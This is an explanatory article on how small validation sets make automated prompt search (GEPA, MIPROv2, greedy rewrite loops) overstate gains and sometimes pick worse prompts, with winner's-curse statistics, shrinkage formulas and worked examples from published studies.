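# Overfitting to small validation sets in automated prompt search

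## How automated prompt search scores its candidates

Automated prompt search is a way to improve a prompt, the text a large language model receives before it does a task. Instead of a person doing this by hand, a program writes many versions of the prompt, scores each one on a set of labelled items called the validation set, and keeps the version with the highest score. If the validation set is small, a prompt can score highest partly because it happens to suit those few items. The search has then overfitted to the validation set, meaning that the prompt it returns does worse on new items than its score suggested. That prompt may even do worse than one the search rejected.

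Automated prompt search can find real gains, for example in sorting messages from bank customers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes a test on Banking77, a public dataset of 13,069 such messages, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. Some labels are as specific as a wrong exchange rate on a cash withdrawal. The model received a message and the list of labels, and the prompt started as one line: "Classify the customer message." In some runs, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote its own prompt. One run ended with a paragraph telling the model to pick the most specific label, avoid broad categories where a label for the exact event exists, and output only the label name. With that prompt, the model labelled 65% of fresh messages correctly. Runs of this kind gained 13 to 15 points on average over the one-line prompt.

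### What the search can change

The most obvious part of a prompt to search over is the instruction, which can be any string of text. A prompt can also contain worked examples, which are labelled items that show the model what a right answer looks like. Their order matters too. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as one instruction paired with one ordered tuple of examples, so the same examples in a different order make a different prompt. With 100 labelled messages, there are about nine billion ways to pick five and put them in order for a single instruction.

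Researchers have disagreed about whether tuning a prompt's instruction or its examples helps more. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, found that tuning only the examples beat tuning only the instruction on most of their tasks. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, got better results from tuning instructions alone than from a joint search over both, and attributed this partly to newer models being better at following instructions. The choice makes little difference to the statistics, because the search has to score many candidates whichever part it varies.

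### The search loop

The search begins with a seed prompt, such as the one-liner above. It runs the task model (the model that will do the work) with this prompt on all n validation items and records the share of correct answers as the prompt's validation score. The seed prompt is now the incumbent, the best prompt so far.

The proposer, which writes new candidates, is usually a language model, sometimes the same one that does the task. In the loop that Hu and Tang built, the proposer receives the incumbent, a description of the task and four items that the task model got wrong, along with the wrong and right answers. It then rewrites the incumbent four ways. The task model answers the same n validation items under each rewrite, and the best rewrite replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. The loop runs for 20 rounds and returns the final incumbent.

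Suppose n is 16 and the incumbent gets 10 messages right. The four candidates get 8, 11, 9 and 12 right. The last candidate replaces the incumbent and raises the validation score from 62.5% to 75%, an apparent improvement of only two messages.

The greedy rule keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current best prompt, however small the margin. Many systems vary the details, for example by keeping a pool of good prompts instead of a single best one, or by scoring a candidate on a few items before using the full set. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe a general version of the loop (propose, score, update, return the best) that also covers earlier optimisers such as APE and OPRO.

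### Training, validation and held-out items

Labelled data does three different jobs here, and it helps to keep the items for each job apart.

Training items are the ones the search can use to write candidates. They include the four failures shown to the proposer and any item that ends up in the prompt as a worked example. Scores on the validation items determine which candidates survive. Held-out items are used only after the search ends, to measure how good the finished prompt is.

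Some papers call the validation set a selection set or a development set, while "test set" usually means held-out items. The sizes of these sets also vary. When Hu and Tang tested two published optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, they gave each one 256 training items and between 16 and 256 validation items, and held out 600 items from both.

### GEPA

Both optimisers come with DSPy, a Python library for building programs out of language-model calls. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves instructions by having a language model read about failures. Its pool of candidates starts with only the seed prompt, which it scores on the full validation set.

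In each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that do best on at least some individual validation items. It draws a small batch of training items, three by default in DSPy, and runs the task model on them with the parent prompt. The proposer receives the parent prompt, what the task model did on each item, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a note on the right answer. It then writes a revised instruction, which GEPA runs on the same batch. If the revision scores higher than the parent, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on every validation item. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget of model calls runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

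GEPA's proposer reads training items but never validation items. Agrawal and colleagues state that validation provides only scores for choosing among candidates, not text to learn from. Those scores still guide the search, because they determine which prompts become parents and which one is finally selected. If the user doesn't supply a validation set, DSPy runs GEPA with the training items for both training and validation, and logs a warning that this makes GEPA overfit its prompts to them.

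### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 does its writing first and its scoring afterwards. According to DSPy's documentation it works in three stages.

In the first stage, it collects worked examples by running the task model on random training items and keeping those it answers correctly, then bundles these into several alternative sets. In the second stage, a language model writes a batch of instructions based on a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the collected examples and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise". The pool of candidates is fixed after this stage.

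The third stage searches for the best combination of an instruction and a set of examples by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick what to try next. By default, each trial scores one combination on a batch of 35 validation items. (The original 2024 version of MIPRO took its batches from the training set.) Every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average and runs it on the whole validation set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest on the whole set. MIPROv2 can also search over instructions alone, as Hu and Tang did with 16 proposed instructions and 24 trials, each on the full validation set.

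MIPROv2 also draws its prompt text from training items and uses validation items only for scoring. Unlike GEPA, it finishes writing this text before computing any validation scores, so those scores can't influence the wording of later candidates.

### A score is an estimate

The person running the search doesn't care about the validation items as such. The bank already knows the labels of those messages. It wants a prompt that works on tomorrow's messages, so the quantity that matters is the candidate's true accuracy: the probability p that the task model, given this prompt, labels a new message from the same source correctly. Nobody can observe p directly. What the search has is the average over n items,

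$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the answer to item i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Schneider and colleagues set out the problem in the same way, with an expected loss that the search would like to minimise and a validation average that has to stand in for it.

How far off is the stand-in? Each $r_i$ is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p, and the variance of such a flip is p(1−p). If the items are independent draws, averaging n of them divides the variance by n:

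$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between a prompt's score and its true accuracy. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 70%, it is about 11 points with 16 items, 4.6 points with 100 and 1.4 points with 1,000. Such a prompt will therefore often score around 60% or 80% on 16 items. The SE shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

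The formula applies to a prompt chosen before anyone looked at the items. The score of such a prompt is right on average, and is about as likely to be too high as too low. This is not true of a prompt that the search picked because it scored highest.

A search relies mostly on differences between scores, which are also noisy. The candidate and the incumbent are scored on the same messages, so only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. In their runs, Hu and Tang found a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item for the difference between a rewrite and its incumbent. That gives a measured gain a standard error of 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256. The two-message gain in the example above was 12.5 points, barely more than one standard error at the noisy end of the 16-item range.

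Some of the scatter comes from the model rather than from the choice of items. Hu and Tang had the task model always take its most probable next word, which should make its answers repeatable. But when they compared runs of the same seed prompt on the same items, up to 1.2% of the Banking77 answers changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that need longer answers, up to 9.8% did.

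### Why validation sets are small

With 1,000 validation items, chance would matter much less. People use fewer for two reasons.

One reason validation sets are small is that labels are scarce. The Banking77 benchmark is already labelled, but a bank setting up its own categories has to pay staff to read and label messages, and in fields like medicine or law those staff are expensive. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues list small datasets among the ordinary conditions of prompt optimization. A sample of 16 items is especially thin for Banking77's 77 categories, because it can include at most 16 of them, and the score contains no information about the rest.

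The other reason is that scoring each candidate takes n model calls. A loop like Hu and Tang's, with four candidates a round for 20 rounds, scores 80 candidates. The table shows how many calls that takes for different validation sets, along with the standard error of a single score at a true accuracy of 70%.

| Validation items (n) | Standard error of one score | Model calls for 80 candidates |
|---|---|---|
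| 16 | about 11 points | 1,280 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 8,000 |
| 256 | 2.9 points | 20,480 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 80,000 |

These numbers are large compared with the budgets people set. For a program with two prompts and 100 examples, DSPy's *GEPA in depth* gives GEPA's three preset budgets as about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 calls. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation took up most of GEPA's calls in their experiments, and they suggest a smaller validation set as one way to reduce the number of calls. With a fixed budget, testing more prompts means testing each one on fewer items.

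The official advice conflicts on how to split examples between training and validation. DSPy's general guide to optimisation says that 30 examples can be useful but 300 is a better target, and it recommends using 80% of them for validation. GEPA's own documentation recommends using 80% for training when there are more than 200 examples and splitting them evenly when there are fewer, with a validation set that is small but representative. Someone with 50 labelled messages who follows the GEPA advice will choose prompts using 25 of them, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points at 70% accuracy.

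Recent papers also use small validation sets. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a GEPA search that chose its prompt on 24 validation tasks, and the final evaluation used 500 held-out tasks. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a GEPA run on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, used 100 validation examples. Most of the GEPA runs in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) used 59 items for training and 59 for validation, with 1,076 held out. The hand-structured baseline in that study was about 79% accurate. At that accuracy, a score from 59 items has a standard error of just over 5 percentage points.

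## Why the winning validation score is too high

The validation score of a single candidate is unbiased, meaning right on average, but the highest score in a group is biased upward, an effect called the winner's curse. The top candidate usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the validation items happened to suit it, so the search picks a prompt whose luck was better than average.

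### Fifty equally good prompts

The effect is easiest to see when no candidate is better than the others. Suppose a proposer writes 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of exactly 70%, and the search scores each one on 20 items. A validation set of 20 is realistic; Schneider and colleagues point out that an earlier study of example selection used sets of that size. Suppose also that the scores are independent, as if every candidate had its own 20 items.

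A typical candidate gets 14 items right. Any one candidate has only about a 3.5% chance of getting 18 or more, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 50 will.

The average best score follows from a short calculation. The best of K candidates gets at most m items right only if all K of them do. If F(m) is the binomial probability that one candidate gets at most m right, the probability for the best candidate is F(m) multiplied by itself K times. Adding these up gives the expected number of right answers for the winner:

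$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = n - \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} F(m)^K.$$

Suppose a search scores 50 candidate prompts on 20 validation items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If their scores are independent, the highest will average about 18.2 correct answers, or 91%, but the winning prompt would still get 70% on new items. If the seed prompt had also scored 70% on the validation set, the log would show a gain of 21 points even though the search had improved nothing.

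A normal approximation makes it easier to see what drives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Here κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The bias is κ_K times the standard error of a single score. For the 50 candidates, this predicts a winning score of 93%, which is slightly too high because real scores can't go above 100%. With 500 validation items instead of 20, it predicts 75%.

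| Candidates, all 70% accurate | Expected best score, 20 items | Expected best score, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% |
| 16 | 87% | 74% |
| 50 | 91% | 75% |
| 500 | 97% | 76% |

(The 20-item column uses the exact count and the 500-item column the approximation.)

Much of the bias comes from the first few candidates. With a 20-item validation set, trying four candidates adds 10 points, while going from 50 candidates to 500 adds only another 6. Trying fewer prompts therefore does little to reduce the bias unless the search tries very few.

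### The optimizer's curse

The bias doesn't depend on the candidates being equally good or their scores being independent. In any fixed group of candidates, let B be the one with the highest true accuracy. The winner scores at least as high as B on every validation set, because the winner has the highest score. The winner's average score across validation sets is therefore at least B's average score, which is B's true accuracy. Since B's true accuracy is at least as high as the winner's, the winner's score is on average either too high or exactly right.

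*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes this point about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, and calls this shortfall "expected disappointment". Its simplest example (quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*) has three options, each worth exactly zero, whose estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

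The idea behind the optimizer's curse is older than the name. The references in *The Optimizer’s Curse* go back to a 1971 paper on competitive bidding in a petroleum journal. The oil company that wins an auction for a drilling site is often the one that most overestimated the site's value, hence the phrase "winner's curse". *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces the term "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler. The post's author had helped write a similar analysis, published a year after theirs.

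The expected disappointment, meaning the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, is smaller when the candidates' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler found this in simulations, and the pattern held after they corrected some of the results for a programming error in 2007. If one prompt is 30 points better than all the others, it will usually win without a lucky score. The disappointment is largest when the candidates are close together, which is common when a language model has written them all by rewording the same prompt.

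People who know about the winner's curse can still be misled by it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two used an estimation method prone to the curse. To test how large the error could be, they simulated assigning refugees to cities to increase employment, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%.

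Prompt search is a much easier case than refugee assignment. Researchers can't observe whether a refugee would have found work in a different city, so they have to estimate it with a model, and the model's errors can remain even when they split the data. In prompt search, they can easily test a prompt on new items if they have spare labelled ones.

### Scoring every prompt on the same items

In the 50-prompt example, each candidate had its own items, but most searches score all candidates on the same ones. Schneider and colleagues do this so that no prompt scores lower merely because its items were harder.

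Take two prompts that are both 70% accurate. On separate items, each prompt's result has a variance of 0.21 per item, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.42. On the same items, only those that exactly one prompt gets right affect the difference. If these are a share q of all items, and the true difference in accuracy is Δ, the variance per item is

$$v = q - \Delta^2.$$

Suppose that on 10% of items, one prompt is right and the other is wrong. If both prompts are scored on the same items, the variance of the per-item score difference is then 0.10, compared with 0.42 if they are scored on separate items. With 16 items per prompt, using the same items lowers the standard error of the difference from about 16 percentage points to 8. Matching that with separate items would take 67 items per prompt.

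Comparing two prompts on the same items takes fewer items per prompt when the prompts tend to make the same mistakes. If two prompts with 70% accuracy made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of items, and using the same items would save nothing. For rewrites of a single prompt, that percentage is usually far lower.

This also makes the winner's curse smaller than in the 50-prompt example. If the 50 candidates share their 20 items and any two of them disagree on 10% of items, the part of each score's noise that differs between candidates has a standard error of 5 points instead of 10. Multiplying by 2.25 gives a bias of about 11 points, so the best score would still be around 81%, even though all the prompts are 70% accurate.

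The rest of the noise shifts all 50 scores together. If the 20 items are unusually easy, the winning score rises, but the same candidate still wins. Unlike the winner's luck, this shared noise is as likely to lower the winning score as to raise it.

### A formula for the winner's curse

Real candidates differ in true accuracy and share their items. Hu and Tang built a model that allows for both, and it predicts how much of a winner's lead is real. It describes one round of the loop, with K rewrites of the incumbent and a fresh set of n items. For rewrite k, the measured gain over the incumbent is

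$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

The true gain Δ_k is rewrite k's true accuracy minus the incumbent's. Hu and Tang assume that true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The mean indicates whether the average rewrite helps or hurts, and s measures how much the rewrites in a round differ in quality. Here s matters most, because if it is zero, the rewrites are all equally good and choosing among them is pointless.

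The term c is noise that all the rewrites in a round share, mostly because the search compares them with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these items, every rewrite appears to have gained more than it did. The last term, η_k, is noise specific to one rewrite, which comes from items it happened to get right or wrong when the others didn't.

A search can measure the specific noise from its own records. Subtracting one rewrite's measured gain from another's removes c, because c is the same for both. The noise that is left has the variance of two specific terms, so the variance of one is half the variance of the difference:

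$$e_\eta^2 = \frac{v_{cc}}{n}, \qquad v_{cc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r_j - r_k).$$

Here r_j and r_k are the results of two rewrites on a single item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In Hu and Tang's runs, v_cc was about 44% to 60% of the variance between a rewrite and its incumbent. The rewrites therefore shared roughly half of the noise in their measured gains, and this shared noise did not affect which rewrite ranked first.

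The winner is the rewrite with the largest sum of true gain and specific noise. These sums have standard deviation σ_w, where σ_w² = s² + e_η². So the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite in its round averages κ_K σ_w, by the same reasoning as in the 50-prompt example.

How much of that lead is real? The search sees only the sum, and true gain and specific noise contribute to it in proportion to their variances. The best guess is that the same proportion of the lead is real:

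$$h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}.$$

This is the shrinkage factor. If it is 0.2 and the winner measured 10 points better than the average rewrite, its expected real lead is 2 points. The other 8 points are the winner's curse. In general, the measured gain overstates the true gain by

$$(1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K = \frac{\kappa_K\, e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}}.$$

This reduces to κ_K times the specific noise when s is zero, as with the 50 equal prompts. It shrinks towards zero when the rewrites differ a lot, which agrees with Smith and Winkler's result.

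The symbol h² comes from animal breeding, where it stands for heritability. If a breeder keeps the cows that gave the most milk, their daughters also give more than average, but not by as much, because part of the mothers' lead over the average came from good feed or a good year. Breeders multiply that lead by h² to predict how much the next generation will improve. Hu and Tang's formula has the same form, with specific noise replacing the effect of a good year.

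The table gives a worked example with four rewrites. It uses a spread of 2.5 points, which Hu and Tang measured when one model rewrote Banking77 prompts for a smaller model, and a v_cc of 0.05, which is within the range of their runs.

| Validation items | Specific noise (points) | Shrinkage factor | Measured lead (points) | Real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.17 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
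| 64 | 2.8 | 0.44 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

As the validation set grows, the winning prompt's measured lead shrinks while its real lead grows. Someone comparing the logs of two searches could easily prefer the one with only 16 validation items, because its winners appear to lead by more.

### The extra bias from accepting only gains

The greedy rule adds another filter because the winner of a round replaces the incumbent only if its measured gain is positive. This creates an upward bias even when the round has only one rewrite.

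Suppose a rewrite is truly 8 points worse than the incumbent, and the standard error of the measured gain is also 8 points. The rewrite scores higher than the incumbent only if luck adds more than 8 points, which happens about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that when this happens, luck adds an average of 1.53 standard errors, or about 12 points here. The logged gain is then around 4 points on average, even though the prompt is 8 points worse.

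The shared noise, c, adds to the overstatement. It averages zero on fresh items, but a round is more likely to end in a replacement when the incumbent was unlucky, so c tends to be positive in those rounds. In the model, the average overstatement for one set of rounds with 16 items was 6.0 points across all rounds and 9.0 points across those that ended in a replacement.

### How Hu and Tang tested it

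To test the model, Hu and Tang estimated the true quality of many prompts on 600 labelled items set aside for each task. They didn't use these items to choose prompts or to show the proposer its failures. Even with 600 items, the measured gain of one prompt over another has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, so their "true" gains are also estimates, though much better than a small validation set can provide.

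The experiments used three tasks. Banking77 and GSM8K are the bank messages and school maths problems described earlier. TREC is a set of 5,952 short questions, and the model has to label each one with one of 50 kinds of answer, such as a date or a definition. Each seed prompt was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." for TREC. With that prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 10.5% of the TREC questions right and a 7-billion-parameter model got 37.2%, so there was plenty of room to improve.

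In most runs, one of these two Qwen2.5 models rewrote its own prompt. In others, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote prompts for the smallest one. These are small models from 2024. Hu and Tang also ran the loop with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which they used as the task model for GEPA and MIPROv2 too.

Hu and Tang worked in two main stages. The exploratory stage had three repeats of each set-up. Its flaw was that the failures shown to the proposer came from the validation set, so a larger validation set also gave the proposer more varied material. For the confirmatory stage, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items and picked 600 new held-out items. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run, then ran eight repeats of the greedy loop with 16, 64 and 256 validation items. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on all three tasks and the 7-billion-parameter model on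 TREC.

They also disclosed that the analysis script was ready only ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and that 12 TREC questions were in both the held-out set and the pool that supplied the other items. Leaving those questions out didn't change the main conclusions.

### How much of the winner's lead was real

The best test of the shrinkage factor comes from a few exploratory runs in which Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on the 600 held-out items. These runs gave them 55 to 152 rewrites for each combination of model, task and software.

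They then simulated a small validation set by randomly splitting the 600 items into n items for choosing a rewrite and the rest for checking it. In each round, they picked the rewrite that scored best on the n items, then compared its lead over the round's average rewrite on those items with its lead on the rest. They did this for 200 splits, nine combinations and values of n from 8 to 256.

With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites in the round was real. The rest was luck, ranging from about half of the lead in the most favourable combination to nearly all of it in the least favourable. These percentages do not apply to the winner's gain over the incumbent.

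The formula predicted these shares fairly well, with an average error of 0.064 on a scale where 1 means that the whole lead is real. Most of the larger errors occurred because a few disastrous rewrites increased the measured spread s, so the formula overestimated how reliably the scores distinguish between the good rewrites. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of gains, the average error fell to 0.034.

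This is good evidence that the model has the right form, but a weak test of its predictions. The spread s came from the same held-out data used to check the prediction, and someone running a search with 16 items wouldn't have that data. The rewrites also came from loops that used 256 items, so they may differ from those a 16-item loop would produce.

Hu and Tang therefore made a harder comparison, using the greedy runs of the confirmatory stage. They took μ and s from the earlier exploratory runs and predicted how much the measured gain of an accepted rewrite would overstate its true gain. This calculation was sound only for the first round of each run, before the loop had used its validation items to make any decisions. The first rounds produced 72 accepted rewrites.

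| Validation items | Observed overstatement (points) | Model's value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The match at 16 items looks better than it is because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. For the smallest model on TREC, the overstatement was 1.9 points and the formula predicted 5.9. On Banking77, it was 12.9 and the formula predicted 7.0. Each of these averages is also noisy, since it rests on only four to six accepted rewrites. Hu and Tang describe the result as "agreement on average, not as calibration", which seems right. The formula is useful for estimating roughly how large the overstatement will be with a given validation set, but not for correcting a particular prompt's score to within a point or two.

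### 250 prompts on GSM8K

Schneider and colleagues studied the same problem without a loop. They built a fixed pool of 250 prompts for GSM8K by combining five instructions with 50 ordered sets of worked examples. They then ran Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with every prompt on 1,319 validation items and 1,319 separate test items. Since the pool never changed, the validation scores could not influence how the prompts were written, so any difference between validation and test scores is due to noise and selection.

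They then simulated smaller validation sets by randomly sampling 10, 50, 100 or 500 items with replacement from the full 1,319, 1,000 times for each size. With 10 items, the prompt with the best validation score could be far from the best on the test items, and this was also true to some extent with 50 and 100. The variance of the scores also matched the p(1−p)/n formula.

It isn't surprising that the 10-item validation set failed. If all 250 prompts had a true accuracy of 70%, about seven would be expected to get all 10 items right, and the search would have to choose among several prompts with perfect scores. Schneider and colleagues report the results only as plots, without giving the average gap for each set size. The plots show that the problem fades gradually as the set grows.

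Selection can matter even with full-sized validation sets. In their main experiments, Schneider and colleagues compared their search method, HbBoPs, with the earlier TRIPLE-SH on ten tasks. With Claude 3 Haiku and the full budget, the prompts HbBoPs found had a relative validation error 1.8% lower than TRIPLE-SH's in the median task, but their test error was 0.6% higher. Both differences are small compared with the variation between tasks, so this isn't evidence that HbBoPs was worse. But someone comparing only validation scores would have seen HbBoPs ahead, when it had no such lead on the test items.

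## When noise makes the search choose a worse prompt

A small validation set can make the winning prompt's score too high, and it can also make the search choose the wrong prompt. A prompt's inflation is the amount by which its validation score exceeds its held-out accuracy. Inflation misleads anyone who reads the score, but choosing the wrong prompt does harm even if nobody reads it, because the bank then runs a worse prompt on its customers' messages.

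The two harms can occur separately. With the 50 equally good prompts, the winner's score was inflated by 21 points, but no other choice would have been better. *SPLICE* (2026), which describes a prompt search method, reports a similar real case. On SST-5, a benchmark for rating the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, one winning prompt scored 59.9% on validation items and 56.3% on test items. The seed prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The gain was 5.9 points on validation items but only 0.1 on test items, so the search barely improved the prompt but didn't make it worse.

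A search can also choose badly when the winner's score is accurate. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 75% but scores 68% by chance, while a rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% scores 70%. Accepting the rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points.

Researchers who tune the settings of machine-learning algorithms face the same two problems. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) discusses over-optimistic performance estimates separately from the risk that tuning ends with settings worse than the defaults. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) argues that choosing worse settings is the main concern, because a search uses validation scores mainly to rank its options.

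### Why the highest score is usually the best guess

Even if most of the winner's lead is luck, picking the winner can still be the right decision. Suppose half the candidate prompts are 65% accurate and half are 75% accurate, and nobody can tell which are which beforehand. The search tests each prompt on a separate set of 20 items.

A candidate with 14 right answers is about equally likely to be one of the better prompts or one of the worse ones. Each additional right answer multiplies the odds that it is one of the better ones by 1.6. At 18 right answers, the odds are almost 7 to 1, and the candidate's expected true accuracy is about 74%. That is far below its score of 90%, but higher than the 70% that a random pick would give on average and higher than the expected accuracy of any candidate with a lower score.

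The same reasoning works for any mix of true accuracies, as long as nothing known before the scoring favours one candidate over another and the search scores every candidate on the same number of items. A higher score then always means a higher expected true accuracy, unless the candidates are all equally good.

In Hu and Tang's model, the shrinkage factor is the same for every rewrite in a round, so shrinkage narrows the gaps between rewrites but doesn't change their order. Even if the top-scoring rewrite's lead shrinks to about 1 point, it is still a better choice than a random pick, whose expected lead is zero.

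*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compares three versions of a prompt search on Web of Lies, a logic benchmark. The first always replaced the current prompt with a new one. The second wrote five new prompts at each step and used validation scores to select one, and it did significantly better than the first (p = 0.0014). The third wrote one new prompt and used validation only to decide whether to keep it, and its improvement over the first was not significant (p = 0.44). The paper concludes that validation helped mainly by finding good prompts rather than by blocking bad ones. However, the experiment covers only one task, and a non-significant result doesn't show that blocking bad prompts is useless.

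### Scores from different numbers of items

The highest score can be a poor guide to the best prompt when some prompts are scored on fewer items than others. Suppose prompt A gets 9 out of 10 items right and prompt B gets 170 out of 200. A scores higher, 90% against 85%, but on only 10 items.

Suppose true accuracies in this pool average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A's score comes from only ten items, so it is weak evidence, and A's expected true accuracy is only about 72%. B's score is much more reliable, and its expected true accuracy is about 81%, so B is the better choice.

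A search has this problem if it tests new candidates on a few items and compares their scores with the averages of candidates it has tested on more items. GEPA and MIPROv2 avoid it in their final choice because both compare scores on the full validation set.

### How large a gain should be before the search accepts it

The incumbent may be better than most of its rewrites, for example because it has already won several rounds or because a person wrote it with care. If so, a rewrite that scores slightly higher on a small validation set is still probably worse.

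How much higher should it score? Take a single rewrite, and let μ and s again be the mean and standard deviation of the true gains that rewrites bring. Let e be the standard error of the measured gain. Before the scoring, the best estimate of the rewrite's true gain is μ. The measured gain moves this estimate part of the way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \hat{\Delta}] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat{\Delta}-\mu) = \frac{s^2\hat{\Delta} + e^2\mu}{s^2+e^2}.$$

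The search should accept the rewrite if this estimate is positive, which happens when

$$\hat{\Delta} > -\frac{\mu e^2}{s^2}.$$

If μ is zero, the threshold is zero and the greedy rule is correct. If rewrites help on average, the threshold is negative, so the search should accept a rewrite that scores slightly lower than the incumbent. If rewrites make prompts worse on average, the threshold is positive and rises with the noise.

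Suppose the average rewrite makes the prompt 5 points worse (μ = −5), s is 3 points, and the per-item variance of the difference is 0.1, which is within the range Hu and Tang measured. Then e² is 0.1/n.

| Validation items | Noise e (points) | Gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 | 35 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Because e² is proportional to 1/n, the threshold is always 5.6 items, so in all three rows the rewrite has to get six more items right than the incumbent. That is a small lead with 256 items, but with 16 it is more than a third of the validation set, and almost no rewrite in this example would reach it. Someone with 16 items and these rewrites would do better to keep the incumbent and stop searching.

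With 16 validation items, the greedy rule accepts 28% of these rewrites, although only 5% are truly better than the incumbent. The accepted rewrites show an average gain of 5.2 points on the validation set but are actually 3.7 points worse. With 256 items, they show an average gain of 1.6 points but are 0.4 points worse, so an acceptance threshold of zero is still slightly too low.

An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this, because its threshold depends only on the noise. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test would require about 13 points with 16 items, which is too little here, and 3.3 points with 256, which is too much.

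For a round with several rewrites, Hu and Tang's full formula treats a rewrite's lead over the round's average separately from the average itself:

$$\text{estimated true gain} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{\sigma_w^2}\,(\hat{\Delta}_k - \bar{m}) + \frac{s^2}{\sigma_w^2 + K e_c^2}\,(\bar{m}-\mu).$$

Here s²/σ_w² is the shrinkage factor, m̄ is the average measured gain of the K rewrites in the round, and e_c² is the variance of the shared noise. The more shared noise there is, the less weight the formula gives to a round in which all the rewrites seem to do well, since the incumbent may have scored low by chance.

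In the earlier example, the incumbent got 10 of 16 messages right and the best of its four rewrites got 12. The winner's measured gain was 12.5 points, and the round's average gain was zero. With the same μ, s and per-item variance as above, and half of the noise shared, the winner's estimated true gain is −5 + 2.8 + 0.3, or about −2 points. The search would choose this rewrite because it had the largest measured gain, but it is probably worse than the incumbent.

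The threshold has practical limits. It is the best rule for a single round on fresh items, and using it requires knowing μ and s, which can't be estimated reliably from a small validation set. Rules based on it also failed to improve Hu and Tang's complete runs.

### How accuracy can fall while every change looks like a gain

As the rewrites become more alike, s gets smaller and the threshold rises without limit. In the extreme case, every rewrite is worse than the incumbent by the same amount. No measured gain could then justify accepting one, because any difference between the rewrites' scores is noise.

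A greedy loop accepts them anyway whenever luck outweighs the harm. Hu and Tang show that, with fresh items each round, the probability of this is

$$p = \Pr\left[\,c + e_\eta \max_k Z_k > |\mu|\,\right],$$

where c and e_η stand for the shared and specific noise, as before, and the Z_k are standard normal draws. Each acceptance lowers true accuracy by |μ|, so the loop loses |μ|p per round on average. Trying more rewrites in each round makes this worse, because the luckiest of them will be luckier. Using more items makes it better.

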